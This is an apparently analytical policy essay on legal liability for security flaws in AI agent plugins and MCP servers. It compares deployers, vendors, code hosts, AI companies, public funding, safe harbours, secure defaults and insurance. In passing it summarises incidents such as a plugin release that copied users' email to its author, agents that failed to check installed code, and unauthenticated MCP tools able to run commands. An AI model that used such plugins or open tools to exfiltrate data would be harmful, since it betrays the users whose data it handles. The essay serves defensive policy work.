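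| Who reads the releases | Sites that benefit | Cost per site per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person clinic | 1 | $1,000 |
| Bank that runs the plugin on ten sites | 10 | $100 |
| WordPress.org | 90,000 | About 1 cent |

In the clinic example, the expected loss from the plugin is $780 a year, so reading every release would cost the clinic more than it could save, even if the reader caught every flaw. A clinic would also have to hire somebody to do the reading, because its staff can't read code. Sharma likewise exempts ordinary end users, such as "a mom-and-pop cupcake shop", and names the commercial firm that builds open-source code into its products as the least-cost avoider.

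For some flaws, reading the plugin doesn't help. AIR describes Plugin4Shell as "a flaw no marketplace can fix" because the agents lacked a check. Changing how the host starts skills prevented most of the attacks that Li and colleagues tried, with no changes to the skills.

Only the deployer, in this case the clinic, knows whether it still uses the chatbot, whether the chatbot needs access to patient records, and which staff have accounts. It can also delete a plugin or turn off an unused feature in minutes. The premise is therefore true of a plugin's permissions, settings and continued use, but mostly false of flaws in its code or in the host.

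If several parties share responsibility, each may assume that another has taken care of a risk. In Calabresi's theory, making one clearly identified party responsible for avoiding the harm prevents both gaps and duplicated work. A law that split responsibility would have to state who must do what.

### A bank and a clinic

Suppose a bank and a two-person clinic install the same free chatbot plugin. Attackers use a missing permission check in one of its functions to copy the messages of 3,000 people from each organisation, and everyone affected suffers the same loss.

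If the maintainer had released a fix a month earlier, the two cases would be alike. Installing an update takes a few minutes in either organisation, and both could have turned on automatic updates. It seems right for both to pay.

Suppose instead that nobody had discovered the flaw. The bank's security team could have found it by logging in with an ordinary customer's account and trying the function. The clinic has only a doctor and a receptionist. Under Hand's test, the bank may well have been negligent, because one check would have protected all its sites. The clinic almost certainly was not, so its patients would receive nothing, while the bank's customers might receive full compensation for the same loss.

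Strict liability treats the victims equally, but a $150,000 claim could easily bankrupt the clinic, and patients can collect little from a bankrupt business. The threat of such a claim also would not have helped the clinic find the flaw.

A deployer's size therefore affects what it could have prevented, but not what the victims lost. The five premises are good grounds for a duty on every deployer to update its plugins and limit what they can access. They support strict liability for a small deployer only if it can insure itself or recover the damages it pays from a party that could have prevented the flaw.

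### Other parties who could pay

Sharma would have the commercial firm that builds open-source code into a product answer for it, because the firm chooses the components and customers can't inspect them. Sharma compares the firm to a car manufacturer, which answers for faulty parts made by others. Sharma also cites an estimate that dealing with a vulnerable component during development costs about 1% as much as replacing it afterwards. The estimate comes from a guide by Microsoft and WhiteSource, which sold tools for this work, so the exact figure deserves caution.

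American policy has moved toward this position and then partly away from it. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a bipartisan body, proposed making "final goods assemblers" of software liable for damage from known flaws they had not patched. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed liability for software vendors, but not for the open-source developers whose components they use. Federal suppliers had to declare that they followed basic security practices, but Choi calls the declaration form weak and full of exemptions. In June 2025 the Trump administration withdrew stricter requirements that its predecessor had added.

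Choi thinks it is impractical to make vendors inspect everything, because a modern product may contain hundreds of components that change constantly. The people who maintain a component often know best how it fails. In a 2020 report, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, proposed extending assembler liability to the operators of major code repositories and app stores. Choi's proposal for code hosts is similar but milder, since a host would be liable only if it had neglected its own duties.

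Makers of AI agents are another candidate for liability. Neither AIR nor Li and colleagues propose this, but their evidence is the strongest available argument for it. Anthropic and OpenAI each closed the Plugin4Shell gap for all users of their agents with one small change. GitHub and Google had not done so by late September 2026. A deployer cannot repair a closed agent and can only avoid some plugins or stop using the agent.

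Unlike the other options, public funding pays for prevention rather than damage. Sharma wants governments to treat open-source software as critical infrastructure and to require everyone who benefits from it to contribute. Germany has paid for some open-source maintenance since 2022 through what is now the Sovereign Tech Agency. XZ Utils, a compression tool on hundreds of millions of computers, illustrates the need. Its only maintainer was an unpaid hobbyist, and several pseudonymous accounts pressed for a change of control. In January 2023 the maintainer gave access to a different account, JiaT75, which had earned trust by contributing code. In February 2024 JiaT75 added a back door, which another programmer found before it spread widely. A second, paid maintainer might have made the pressure much less effective.

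Small AI plugins would rarely qualify for such funding. Sharma's test is whether an essential service depends on the code, so a plugin with one user could qualify if that user were a water company. But nobody has a complete list of which organisations use which projects, so governments would struggle to find the plugins that qualify before something went wrong.

| Who would pay | Proposed by | What the proposal would miss |
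|---|---|---|
| Firms that build open-source code into products | Sharma, the Solarium Commission and the Biden administration | Skills and MCP servers that deployers install directly |
| Code hosts and registries | Choi and the Atlantic Council | Remote servers whose operators publish no code |
| Careless authors of free code | Choi | Authors who are anonymous or have no money |
| AI companies whose agents load plugins | None of these authors | Wrapper plugins, which run without an agent |
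| The public, by funding maintenance | Sharma | Most small plugins, and compensation for victims |

### What four policy designs would have changed

#### Duties scaled to size

A law could demand more from larger organisations. According to Choi, the law professor Paul Ohm proposed in 2018 that an online service's duty of care should grow faster than its number of users. Under such a law, a bank might have to test each plugin before use, while a clinic would only have to keep its plugins updated and delete those it no longer needs.

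How heavy the duty is depends on how the law measures size. A law that counts users would put a heavy duty on Meow, the sole developer of a plugin on 90,000 sites, while one that counts employees would put almost none on a two-person company whose agent reads a million people's email. The number of people whose data is at risk is probably the best measure for deployers, although regulators would find it harder to check than a staff list.

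#### A safe harbour for prompt patching

A safe harbour protects people from liability if they meet a stated standard, such as installing each security fix within seven days. It would suit small deployers because they could easily tell whether they had complied. The Solarium Commission's proposal has a similar effect because it would hold assemblers liable only for known flaws they had not patched.

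A safe harbour for deployers who update promptly could do harm if it covered every release. Deployers of postmark-mcp who installed each release immediately received the version that copied their email to its author. The safe harbour should therefore cover only fixes for published flaws. For leaks like the one in AI Engine, where a stolen token kept working after the update, it should also require deployers to replace the token.

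The rule also gives victims nothing when no fix exists. Making the vendor liable after a reasonable period without a fix would give it a strong reason to release one. With Plugin4Shell, this would have put pressure on GitHub and Google instead of on Copilot and Gemini CLI users.

#### Secure defaults required of hosts

Secure defaults would probably have prevented the most harm. If WordPress had left plugins' web addresses out of its public index unless the developer asked for a listing, AI Engine's tokens would not have appeared there. The change would make the index less useful to programs that use it to find out what a site can do.

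Padilla describes a similar gap for remote MCP servers. The MCP specification makes OAuth optional, and popular hosting platforms give each server a public address without requiring a login. Padilla found 687 tools that could run system commands and had no access controls. If platforms required a credential by default, strangers could probably no longer use many of these tools.

A default cannot stop a plugin from misusing access it needs, as postmark-mcp did. Regulators would also have to write the list of required defaults and update it as agents change, and attackers could find new gaps faster than that.

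The table compares these three designs across five of the cases.

| Case | Duties scaled to size | Safe harbour for prompt patching | Secure defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Engine token leak | Large sites might have tested the setting | Faster updates, but stolen tokens would still work unless replaced | Token stays out of the public index |
| postmark-mcp | Large firms might have noticed that Postmark did not publish it | Could reward installing the hostile version | Pinning by default would have kept existing users on the earlier version |
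| ClawHub skills started through a shell | Little change, because the flaw is in the host | No change without a fix to the host | Most of the test attacks fail |
| Plugin4Shell | Large firms might have limited agents' access | No fix to install for two of the four agents | Agents would have had to check the installed commit |
| LangFlow | Its owner, IBM, might have had to answer sooner | No change until a fix existed | Visitors could not add commands |

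#### Insurance

Insurance could have compensated the victims of these flaws, though it would not have fixed any of them. An insurer might also offer a lower premium to deployers who keep an inventory of plugins or use automatic updates, much as some insurers require locks on doors. Insurance suits deployers better than maintainers, who, as Choi notes, are unlikely to have liability coverage. A clinic can spread the cost of the premium among its patients through its fees.

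Insurance premiums would be difficult to set because estimates of how many plugins have exploitable flaws vary enormously, and few studies report how often attackers use those flaws. Insurance would also weaken the incentive that liability is meant to create if premiums did not depend on how careful the deployer was.

A single flaw can also affect many policyholders at once. If attackers breached one in 200 of the 90,000 sites that run AI Engine and each breach cost $150,000, claims would quickly reach about $68 million. The total would probably be far lower, because most of those sites hold much less sensitive data than a clinic does. Even so, an insurer would likely limit what it pays for any one flaw, which could leave some small deployers uninsured for the kind of breach where they most need cover.
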